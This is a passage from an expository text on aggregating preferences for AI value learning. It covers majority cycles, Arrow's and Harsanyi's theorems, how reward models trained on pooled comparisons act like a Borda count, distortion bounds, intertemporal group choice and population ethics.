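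His approach does suggest a practical method for a value learner that knows a group's procedure. If Alice cuts and Bob chooses, the final division reveals little about what the pair wants. But Alice's cut shows which pieces she considers equal, and Bob's choice shows which he prefers. The learner therefore gets a set of preferences for each person instead of one unhelpful set for the pair.

### The dispute over markets

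The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Nate Soares disagreed about whether a market has a utility function. Both agreed that nobody can reliably drain resources from a good market through a cycle of trades. Wentworth argued that this isn't enough to give a market a utility function, because a system with one also never passes up a sure gain, and markets often do.

He first points out that a market's response to an offer depends on who owns what. In a simplified version of his example, Alice's utility is 2 ln(peppers) + ln(mushrooms) and Bob's is ln(peppers) + 2 ln(mushrooms). The market holds about 100 of each in total, and an outsider offers 10 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns almost everything, the trade changes her utility by 2 ln(1.1) + ln(0.9), or about +0.09, so the market accepts. If Bob owns almost everything, the trade changes his utility by ln(1.1) + 2 ln(0.9), or about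 −0.12, so the market refuses. No utility function over the market's total holdings can explain both responses.

Soares replied that these are the wrong outcomes to consider. He said the market could have preferences about who gets what, in which case a gain for Alice and a gain for Bob are different events. Wentworth answered with two trades. In the first, which Alice blocks, she loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, which Bob blocks, he loses two mushrooms and Alice gains three peppers. Yet accepting both would leave Alice two peppers richer and Bob no worse off.

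Soares thinks that sufficiently clever traders would accept both trades, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper and each would have gained one pepper overall. Wentworth pointed out that this requires side deals outside the market. The organs of a body, which share out energy in a somewhat market-like way, will not start making such deals. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding losing cycles, but he denied that this is much evidence about very capable agents.

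Most of the disagreement goes away once we separate existing groups from ideally rational ones. A value learner has to deal with existing groups. In the original example, the two fishers each pass up a sure gain of 2 every day because they cannot make a binding deal. Soares's traders are more like the fishers after they form their cooperative.

If Wentworth is right about ordinary markets, a value learner could model a market as a set of utility functions whose owners each have a veto. It would then interpret refusals differently. A single agent's refusal of a trade is evidence that it prefers what it has, but a market may refuse a trade because one participant objected while the rest wanted it. The learner couldn't tell from the refusal whether the objector would have agreed in return for compensation. Wentworth suspects that most individual people are also better described this way. If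 so, a person's refusal to change her life might sometimes reflect a stalemate between her competing wants, which a learner could mistake for contentment.

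## Combining the preferences of separate people

A value learner that models each member of a group separately avoids inferring tastes that nobody has. But it ends up with several utility functions and often only one decision to make, such as what a household's only robot should do next. More data on behaviour would not show how to combine the functions, because the question is what ought to count as the group's preference.

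### Majorities that go round in circles

Ruth, Sam and Tom share a house and a robot that has time for one job on Saturday.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Garden | Kitchen | Workshop |
| Sam | Kitchen | Workshop | Garden |
| Tom | Workshop | Garden | Kitchen |

Ruth and Tom prefer the garden to the kitchen. Ruth and Sam prefer the kitchen to the workshop, and Sam and Tom prefer the workshop to the garden. Whichever job the robot starts, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Each person's preferences are consistent, so the cycle comes only from combining them.

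Suppose the robot holds a vote between two jobs and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with garden against kitchen, the workshop wins in the end. If it starts with kitchen against workshop, the garden wins, and if it starts with workshop against garden, the kitchen wins. Whoever programs the order of the votes therefore chooses the job.

Cycles are not very common when there are few options. If three people each rank three jobs at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. For a large population the figure is about 9%, and it rises as the number of options grows.

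### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a single ranking for the group, where there are at least three options. He asked for five things:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
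- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on what anyone thinks of Z.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule for a finite group can satisfy all five conditions. Every practical method violates at least one of them or uses information that his rules don't use.

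| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on every pair | A ranking with no cycles |
| Points for each place in a person's ranking | Independence from other options |
| Majority vote, but only where opinions lie along a line | Working for any combination of rankings |
| Rank X above Y only if everybody does | A complete ranking, since most pairs stay undecided |
| A fixed list of priorities that ignores what people want | Following unanimous preferences |
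| Let Ruth decide | The ban on dictators |
| Add up utilities | The restriction to rankings, since it also needs strengths of preference |

Some of these have only minor drawbacks in the right setting. If the housemates are choosing a temperature, each probably has a favourite and likes other settings less the further they are from it. The middle person's favourite then beats every other setting in a head-to-head vote, and no cycle can arise. Saturday jobs have no natural order like this, so the same argument doesn't apply to them.

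Arrow's theorem shows only that, for each rule, some combination of rankings will make it break one of the conditions. A designer may reasonably accept a rule that rarely breaks them. A value learner usually infers utility functions, which contain more information than rankings, so the obvious way to try to get around the theorem is to add up the utilities.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. It concerns preferences over gambles, such as a 50% chance of the garden and a 50% chance of the kitchen, and has three premises:

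- Each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough that a utility function represents them, with the person preferring whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.
- The group's preferences over the same gambles are consistent in the same way, so the group has a utility function too.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent between them.

It follows that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

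U = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + constant.

If Ruth, Sam and Tom are each indifferent between two gambles, the group must be too. So the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on their three expected utilities. The group also evaluates a gamble by averaging over its possible outcomes, as each person does. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, the value to the group must therefore be halfway between the values of the two gambles, just as it is for each person. In general, only a weighted sum of the three expected utilities has this property.

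The theorem does not restrict the size of the weights. With only these premises, a weight could even be zero or negative. If the group must also prefer whatever one person prefers when everyone else is indifferent, every weight is positive, but Ruth's preferences could still count a thousand times as much as Sam's.

Critics also dispute the premise that a group should evaluate gambles as a person does. If Ruth and Sam both need the only available kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ruth. But a weighted sum can never rank the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, as Ngo's cake example showed. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that people care about being treated fairly, so fair treatment belongs in the description of the outcome. Harsanyi's argument also works only if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Amartya Sen objected that a function representing someone's choices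 between gambles need not measure how well off she is, so a sum of such functions need not be a sum of welfare.

### Why choices do not settle the weights

Suppose Tom moves out and the learner infers these utilities for the other two:

| | Garden | Kitchen | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **1** |
| Sam, doubled | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **New total** | **4** | **5** | **2** |

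With the first set of numbers for Sam, the robot should do the garden, and with the second it should do the kitchen. Yet both sets describe the same choices by Sam, and both rank the jobs in the same order. Offering him gambles doesn't show which set is right, because on either scale he is indifferent between the workshop for certain and a coin toss between the garden and the kitchen. His mistakes don't show it either, because b could be half as large, as with the apple and the bun.

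Giving Sam a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling his utilities, so choosing Harsanyi's weights and choosing the utility scales are the same problem. To solve it, a designer needs an interpersonal comparison based on something other than the two people's choices.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, made an early proposal for combining the preferences of all of humanity. The AI system first learns a model of human society by observing it. It then has the modelled version of every living person rate a possible future from 0 to 1, and acts to raise the average rating. Parents or guardians answer for young children. The ratings come from people as they are now, so the system gains nothing by making people easier to please. Anyone who would be dead in the model gets a rating of 0, because leaving the dead out of the average would reward the system for the deaths of dissatisfied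 people.

Hibbard admits that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values". He argues that a powerful system that couldn't combine people's values would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator. He compares limiting each person's utility values to between 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote". He also expects averaging to filter out inconsistencies in individual ratings. That should work for random errors, but if most people underrate distant risks, averaging won't correct that.

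Using the same range for everyone treats a person with little at stake as if he had as much at stake as anyone else. It also makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. On scales from 0 to 1, Ruth's utilities for the garden, kitchen and workshop become 1, 0.25 and 0, and Sam's become 0, 1 and 0.5, so the kitchen beats the garden by 1.25 to 1. If a fourth job is added, clearing the attic, which Ruth rates at 0 and Sam at −8, Ruth's scaled numbers don't change. Sam's scale now runs from −8 to 2, which puts the garden at 0.8, the kitchen at 1 and the workshop at 0.9. The garden then wins by 1.8 to 1.25, although neither person has changed their mind about the original jobs.

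Hibbard considers maximising the lowest rating instead, an idea from John Rawls's theory of justice. He rejects it partly because a single inconsolable person could absorb all the system's efforts. His compromise passes each rating through a curve that flattens towards the top, so raising a low rating counts for more. If the curve is a square root, two people at 0.5 score an average of 0.71, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 score 0.63. This takes some account of inequality, but it relies even more heavily on a rating of 0.1 meaning the same for both people.

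Economists and philosophers have proposed several other ways to set the scales, or to do without them.

| Proposal | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Give everyone's utilities the same variance across the options | It assumes equal stakes, and the result can change when someone adds an option or splits one in two |
| Measure stakes by what each person would pay | An extra pound usually means less to the rich, so their wishes count for more |
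| Treat the smallest difference each person can notice as one unit | People who notice finer differences count for more |
| Ask an impartial observer to imagine living each person's life with that person's tastes | Observers may disagree, and nobody ever faces the choice, so behaviour can't settle it |
| Pick the option with the largest product of each person's gains over what happens if they fail to agree (Nash bargaining) | People who can manage well without an agreement get more |

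Nash bargaining is the only one of these methods that doesn't require putting people's utilities on a common scale. If the robot stays idle unless Ruth and Sam agree, and both rate idleness at 0, the products of their utilities are 0 for the garden, 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the workshop. Doubling Sam's utilities doubles all three products, so the kitchen still has the highest. But Nash bargaining describes what two people might settle for, not what would be best for them.

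Value learners that use the same b for everyone apply something close to the smallest-noticeable-difference rule, so they give less weight to the preferences of a person who chooses carelessly than to those of someone who answers the same questions with care.

Hardly anybody doubts that one person's broken leg is worse than another's mild boredom, so it seems too strong to conclude, as some people have, that comparisons between persons are meaningless. But ordinary judgement is too rough to supply the exact numbers that a weighted sum requires.

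### What happens when training pools everyone's comparisons

Developers who fit one reward function to the pooled comparisons of all their raters are also choosing weights, even if they never mention them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) classes differences between raters as an example of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model.

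They prove that the fitted reward ranks the answers by their Borda count. In its usual form, this voting rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often.

Take 100 raters and three answers to a question. Fifty-one raters rank them A, B, C and forty-nine rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats B by 51 to 49 and beats C by 51 to 49, so it wins every head-to-head vote. The Borda scores are:

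- A: 51 × 2 + 49 × 0 = 102
- B: 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149
- C: 51 × 0 + 49 × 1 = 49

So B comes first. If every rater compares every pair once, fitting the noisy-choice formula to their pooled comparisons gives B a reward about 0.71 above A's and C one about 0.80 below A's. The table compares the votes with the fitted model's predictions.

| Comparison | Actual votes | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
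| A against B | 51 to 49 | 33 to 67 |
| A against C | 51 to 49 | 69 to 31 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 82 to 18 |

The model gets every individual result wrong, and it even predicts that B will beat A comfortably. But its totals are right, with 102 wins for A, 149 for B and 49 for C. The best fit always matches each answer's actual total. Since an answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, the rewards must rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

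Everyone ranks B first or second, and if the 51 like it nearly as much as A, it is the better choice. But suppose the 51 rate A at 1, B at 0.01 and C at 0, while the 49 rate B at 1 and A at 0. Then A has the higher average utility, 0.51 against 0.495 for B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so raters who always pick the answer they prefer would produce the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it has.

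The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins the vote 51 to 49. A developer who adds more answers like C to the training set therefore helps B, probably without knowing it.

In an example from the paper, a company trains an assistant for students applying to American colleges. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Say 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 50. Showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

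The Borda count puts every rater's preferences on the same scale. It scores an answer by averaging its percentile in each rater's ranking. If a student who badly needs the grant and one who is merely curious about it place an answer about it at the same percentile, their preferences count equally. This gives too little weight to strong needs, though as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

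It also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 51 claim to prefer C to B, the scores become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, and they get the answer they wanted. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that any rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance, and that can produce at least three different winners, is either a dictatorship or open to this kind of manipulation. Lying in this example is also risky, because C finishes only two points behind A even though everybody honestly thinks B is better than C.

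Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a partial remedy on a real data set in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone, but that model was useless for judging helpfulness. The remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement. In one version, judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak figure from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

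That experiment mixed two sets of instructions, and mixing different people's preferences may work differently. Judging an answer by its lowest plausible score is close to Rawls's rule of looking after the worst-off. It suits screening out harmful answers, but it could let a few raters block anything they dislike.

### How far pooled training can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users compare answers according to the noisy-choice formula, all with the same b. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average utility that was possible.

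Noise helps because users make more mistakes when their preference is weak, so the votes partly reflect strength of preference. In the example of answers A and B, if the 51 rate A at 1 and B at 0.5, while the 49 rate B at 1 and A at 0, then with b at 5 the 51 pick A only 92% of the time and the 49 pick B more than 99% of the time. B now wins by about 52.5 to 47.5. The comparisons contain less of this information when users are more reliable.

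Even so, there is a limit to what any method can guarantee if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. The distortion is at least

(b / 2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)).

The proof uses a population with two blocs. With b = 5, a minority of 20% rates one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, and the remaining 80% rate the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.08, so it is 2.5 times as good. But the minority almost always votes for it, while the majority votes against it only somewhat more often than not. These votes almost exactly balance, and the special answer wins about half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the data don't distinguish the best answer and a method can only pick at random.

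Standard training can do worse than this limit, but Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the limit when it can choose any answer.

| b | How often users pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

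In practice developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and this can make the loss far larger. Suppose that most comparisons in the data involve a popular answer Z that the original model almost never gives. Training then mostly has to choose between two other answers, X and Y, but it scores them mainly by how each does against Z. A tiny minority that loves Y can make Y do slightly better than X against Z, so the model learns to give Y even though nearly everyone mildly prefers X. In cases like this the distortion grows exponentially with b, and if the developer samples the pairs in certain correlated ways, it has no bound in terms of b.

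An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head votes. Gölz and colleagues prove that it reaches the lowest possible distortion, with or without the requirement to stay close to the original model. This guarantee covers only the worst case. With 51 fully reliable raters who like B half as much as A, Nash learning would pick A, for an average utility of 0.51, while the Borda count would pick B, for an average of 0.745.

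Collecting several comparisons from each user might allow a method to get below the limit by taking into account which comparisons come from the same person. Standard training and Nash learning don't use this information, so the limit still applies to them.

These bounds assume an answer to the problem of scales, because putting everybody's utilities between 0 and 1 and giving everybody the same b is an interpersonal comparison much like Hibbard's. The theorems show how far training can fall short of the average on that scale, but they give no reason to think the scale is right.

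### Learning several value systems

Some researchers try to avoid using a single average. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that members of a society roughly agree on what each value means but weigh the values differently. For example, everyone might agree on which way of driving is safer but disagree about how much safety matters compared with arriving early.

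Their method learns a reward function for each value, which the whole society shares. It also learns a small number of ways to weight the values, one for each group of people. It starts from comparisons in which people say which of two courses of action is better overall, and which is better on each value. It assigns each person to the group whose weighting best predicts their comparisons, adjusts the reward functions and weightings to fit, and repeats. Meanwhile, it learns a policy for each group and collects new comparisons between the behaviours these policies produce.

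Both tests used simulated people. In one, 15 firefighters with five different weightings among them balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 car users with 14 weightings among them balanced reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The table gives the share of each agent's overall preferences that its group's weighting reproduced, averaged over agents and ten runs.

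| Test | Earlier grouping method | Existing method that doesn't form groups itself | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Car | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |

The new method found four or five groups of firefighters and four to six groups of car users. A few weightings can therefore describe a fairly varied population, at least when it fits the method's assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that results varied between runs and that two groups sometimes ended up with the same policy. In the firefighter test, fewer than half of the groups' policies were among the best available trade-offs, although most came close.

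The simulated agents shared the same underlying meaning for each value, so the tests don't show what happens when people disagree about what safety is. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a companion study of single agents, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also used simulations, including one of route choice based on Shanghai's roads. They note that how a person weighs values is harder to infer when the values tend to go together. If the safest road is usually also the most comfortable, choosing it shows little about which matters more to the person.

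Learning several value systems works best when each group can have its own policy. Two car users can have cars that drive differently, but a crew at a single fire needs one plan, and Ruth and Sam share one robot. For shared decisions, the method shows the disagreement, but someone else must decide how much weight to give each value system.

### Whether real preferences are orderly enough

A common reply to all these results is that they allow for more varied disagreement than real people have. This is a good reply for majority cycles. A count across 37 studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or about 9%, and the true rate is probably lower because researchers are more likely to write about elections that have cycles. Opinions on many political questions also lie roughly along a line, which rules cycles out.

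A similar result holds for pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent across answers. These conditions may roughly hold for raters judging which of two summaries is clearer, but they don't hold for the Pell Grant, where opinions about one piece of information split by income.

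But most of the failures above can occur with very few distinct sets of preferences. The 51 and the 49 have only two rankings between them, which produce no cycle and fit on a line. The limit on distortion comes from a population of two blocs, and the problem of scales arises with just two people, each of them consistent. So evidence that cycles are rare does little to show that pooled training is safe.

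A better test is to measure the loss directly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison per person, always in favour of the higher-rated coffee. The theory offers no guarantee when comparisons are this reliable. They then calculated the distortion for six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children, and averaged the worst group's figure over many runs.

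| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 |
| Choosing a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| New method, which adapts to group membership | 1.08 |

A figure of 1.28 is much better than the theory's worst case, which supports the reply. However, training on everybody's comparisons served the worst-off group less well than picking coffees at random. It raised average satisfaction but lowered satisfaction for several groups. In a second test, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 characters. The figures were 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the new method.

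Brodkey and colleagues also prove that their method's distortion for a group approaches 1, meaning no loss, when the group's members share a favourite that the system is allowed to serve. Agreement therefore helps only within groups that the system can recognise, for instance from a user's account settings.

The losses probably look small because the experiment used coffee. Even under random choice, the worst-served group lost only about a tenth of its possible satisfaction. The experiment also kept both the learned policies and the benchmark fairly close to an even mix of the four coffees, which narrowed the gap between good and bad choices. Losses could be much larger where a few people have a great deal at stake, as with the college grant, but neither test included such a case.

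## Populations that decide and change over time

Adding up people's preferences or taking a vote settles one decision for one fixed group. Households and nations make many decisions, and over the years their members change their minds, die and are replaced. Even if nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind, a group's decisions over time can resemble those of an inconsistent person.

### A fixed group with different degrees of patience

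Two people share every benefit equally and choose the option with the highest average of their discounted utilities. The impatient one multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for every period of waiting, and the patient one multiplies it by 0.8. Both discount exponentially, so neither reverses a plan.

| Weight on a benefit that arrives | Now | Next period | In two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient person | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
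| Patient person | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 1 | 0.65 | 0.445 |

The pair takes 10 now over 15 next period, because 15 × 0.65 is 9.75. When the same choice is one period away, the 10 is worth 6.5 and the 15 is worth 6.675, so the pair plans to wait for the 15. But when the date comes, it takes the 10. Like the earlier pair who chose between $100 and $130, these two would look to a learner like one person with a bias towards the present. If an AI system tried to correct this apparent bias by holding the pair to its plan, it would overrule the impatient person, who wanted the 10 all along.

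The pair seems more patient about distant dates because the impatient person's discounted utilities soon become too small to affect the average. In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t periods away is 1 / (1 + t). This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, so a record can fit that formula perfectly even though nobody in the population discounts hyperbolically.

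The pair is an instance of a theorem in Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), which a journal published in 2015. It assumes that everyone evaluates the same stream of benefits, discounts exponentially and prefers more to less in each period. It then asks for a smooth utility function for the group that meets two conditions:

- If everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
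- The group's ranking of two streams stays the same when both move back by a period, or when a part that they have in common changes.

Jackson and Yariv prove that such a group must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members share a discount factor, the group must also adopt that member's tastes, which makes the member a dictator.

A compromise discount factor of 0.65 can make the group reject a change that both members want. Suppose a proposal would give the pair an extra 41 now, take away 130 next period and give back 100 the period after. The impatient person values this at 41 − 65 + 25 = 1, and the patient person at 41 − 104 + 64 = 1, but at a discount factor of 0.65 it is worth 41 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −1.25. Jackson and Yariv's proof constructs a proposal of this kind for any discount factor that doesn't belong to a member.

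Voting doesn't solve the problem either, and the person with the median discount factor doesn't always decide the result. Jackson and Yariv show that if the members have the same tastes within each period, and no majority of them has the same discount factor, majority votes over streams of benefits can cycle, like the housemates' votes about the robot. In their laboratory experiments, volunteers chose payments for other people who had been assigned different discount factors. About three quarters of the volunteers showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

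Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem also assumes time invariance, meaning that the group ranks future streams the same way at every date. Without this assumption, a group can keep to its plans by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. The pair starts with equal weights. After one period the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8, or about 38% and 62%. The pair's average discount factor is now about 0.68 instead of 0.65, so 15 next period is worth about 10.3, and the pair waits as planned.

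The drawback is that the impatient person has less than 1% of the weight after ten periods. Millner and Heal defend this with the example of Ada and Bertha, twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who gave the twins equal weight at every date would give Ada some of Bertha's savings so that both had the same amount left. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

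The argument is weaker when different people make the decisions at different dates. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation finds enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Past and future citizens have no vote, so each generation weighs its own members' opinions afresh and may well overturn the previous generation's plans. Millner and Heal offer this as a description of how nations behave and don't claim that it is right.

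They also point out that Jackson and Yariv's volunteers made only one-off choices and had no chance to reverse a plan, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have. For real households, they cite Adams and colleagues' (2014) study of consumption, which rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for shifting weights.

Observing the members one at a time doesn't show which rule the group should follow. A person who discounts exponentially behaves the same way whether she looks only at the future or cares about her whole life since some starting date. A value learner therefore has to find out what the members agreed about past benefits, or make an ethical judgement about how to treat those benefits.

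### When members disagree about the facts

Weights can also shift because members have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

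If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

Critch and Russell prove that if neither person can expect to do better without the other expecting to do worse, the robot must follow two rules. It must use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability which that person gave to whatever the robot has since observed. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red:

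| | Starting weight | Probability given to red | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but here it changes whose interests count for more. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the products would stay in proportion, so the weights would never change. Harsanyi's theorem covers that case.

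No fixed weights would do as well. With more than two thirds of the weight on Alice, the robot would give her the whole cake whatever its colour. With less than one third, it would give Bob the whole cake, and with anything in between, it would halve the cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but Critch and Russell show that one person would still expect less than 27.

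A learner that watched the robot could still fit the record with a utility function that ranks "Alice eats red cake" and "Bob eats green cake" above everything else, although neither person cares about the colour. But that function would fail to predict later choices, because the robot keeps the new weights. Suppose that the next evening the robot must choose between Alice's favourite film and Bob's, and each person would get 10 from their own favourite and nothing from the other. The robot picks Alice's film, but it would have picked Bob's if the cake had been green. The people, their tastes and the options are the same in both cases, so no fixed utility function over the films can predict the choice. The learner would need to know what each person had forecast.

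The bet is attractive only because at least one of them is wrong. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average from the bet and 20 from sharing. A robot that knew this would do better to tell them than to settle the bet. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They also recognise that such an agreement succeeds only if the loser keeps to it, and Bob, who now has a tenth of the weight, might not.

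### When the members change

A town of 100 adults is deciding whether to allow a wind farm. Over twenty years, 40 residents die or move away, and 40 others grow up or move in.

| | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 |
| Died or moved away | 30 | 10 |
| Grew up or moved in | 10 | 30 |
| Twenty years later | 40 | 60 |

The majority has flipped although nobody has changed their mind. The two polls would look the same if all the original residents had stayed and 20 opponents had become supporters. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to follow the same people over time. Support can even rise between the polls when the only people who change their minds turn against the wind farm. If five of the remaining supporters had done so, the second poll would still show 55 to 45 in favour.

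The difference matters to a value learner because a person who changes her mind has held both views and can explain why she switched. If she learned that the turbines were quieter than she had feared, her later view is probably the better guide to what she wants. When the change comes from turnover, nobody has compared the two views. The new majority may still be entitled to decide, but its existence is not evidence that the old one was mistaken. A learner that modelled the town as a single agent would infer that the town had changed its mind, and might look for an argument that had persuaded it.

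People who will live a century from now are harder to model because they have not yet done anything a learner could observe. How much oil a nation leaves in the ground shows how much its present citizens care about their descendants, but little about what those descendants will want. Millner and Heal describe an ideal welfare function that adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone, including people not yet born. Its weights are purely ethical, and present citizens would have to set aside their own opinions about how much the future matters. We can safely guess that future people will want clean water, because they will have bodies like ours, but their other tastes will depend partly on the world we leave them.

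Our decisions also affect who will exist. As Derek Parfit pointed out, a policy that changes when couples meet and have children changes which children are born. So there is no fixed list of future people whose preferences a learner could predict before choosing a policy.

Maximising total utility and maximising average utility always favour the same option when the population is fixed, but they can favour different options when a decision changes the number of people. Suppose one policy leads to 100 people with a utility of 10 each, and another to 300 people with 5 each. The first policy has the higher average utility, but the second has the higher total, 1,500 compared with 1,000.

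| | 100 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 10 | 5 |
| Total utility | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Total utility after subtracting 4 from everyone's | 600 | 300 |

The average favours the smaller population and the total favours the larger one, but if we subtract 4 from everyone's utility, the total no longer favours the larger one. The subtraction doesn't change anyone's choices, because it lowers the utility of all of a person's options equally. Behaviour therefore can't show where zero lies, but the total's ranking of populations of different sizes depends on it. Someone has to decide the level of utility above which an additional life raises the total.

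Averages avoid this problem but create others. Adding a happy person who affects nobody else counts as a loss if she is slightly less happy than average, and adding a miserable person counts as a gain if everybody else is more miserable. Totals rank a large enough population of lives barely worth living above any smaller population of excellent ones, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

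If the generations never end, even treating them equally becomes difficult. Suppose each generation is either well off, which counts as 1, or badly off, which counts as 0. It seems reasonable to require that a future be better if some generation gains and none loses, and that swapping two generations' fortunes make no difference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003) that no function that assigns a number to each endless future can meet both conditions.

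The proof builds a pair of futures for every real number between 0 and 1. Within each pair, one more generation is well off in the second future than in the first, so the second must score higher, leaving a gap between their scores. Both futures in a larger number's pair must score higher than both in a smaller number's pair, so the gaps never overlap. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are more real numbers than fractions.

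Each of the usual methods gives up one of the conditions. Discounting favours earlier generations. A long-run average over infinitely many generations doesn't change when only one of them gains. If we compare only some futures and leave the rest unranked, the group has no utility function.

The theorem is less troubling if humanity will eventually die out. If every generation has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, the expected sum of utilities is finite, and later generations count for less only because they are less likely to exist. The result then depends heavily on the estimated risk, which researchers can't infer from what people want.

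### Learning from nine centuries of text

Since nobody can observe future people, a machine might instead study how values changed in the past and project those changes forward. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for this in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text, mostly in English, written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they retrained two sizes of Llama 3, an open-weight language model, on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each century. The researchers convert each model's answers to questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews into 19 numbers, which they compare to measure how close two models' values are.

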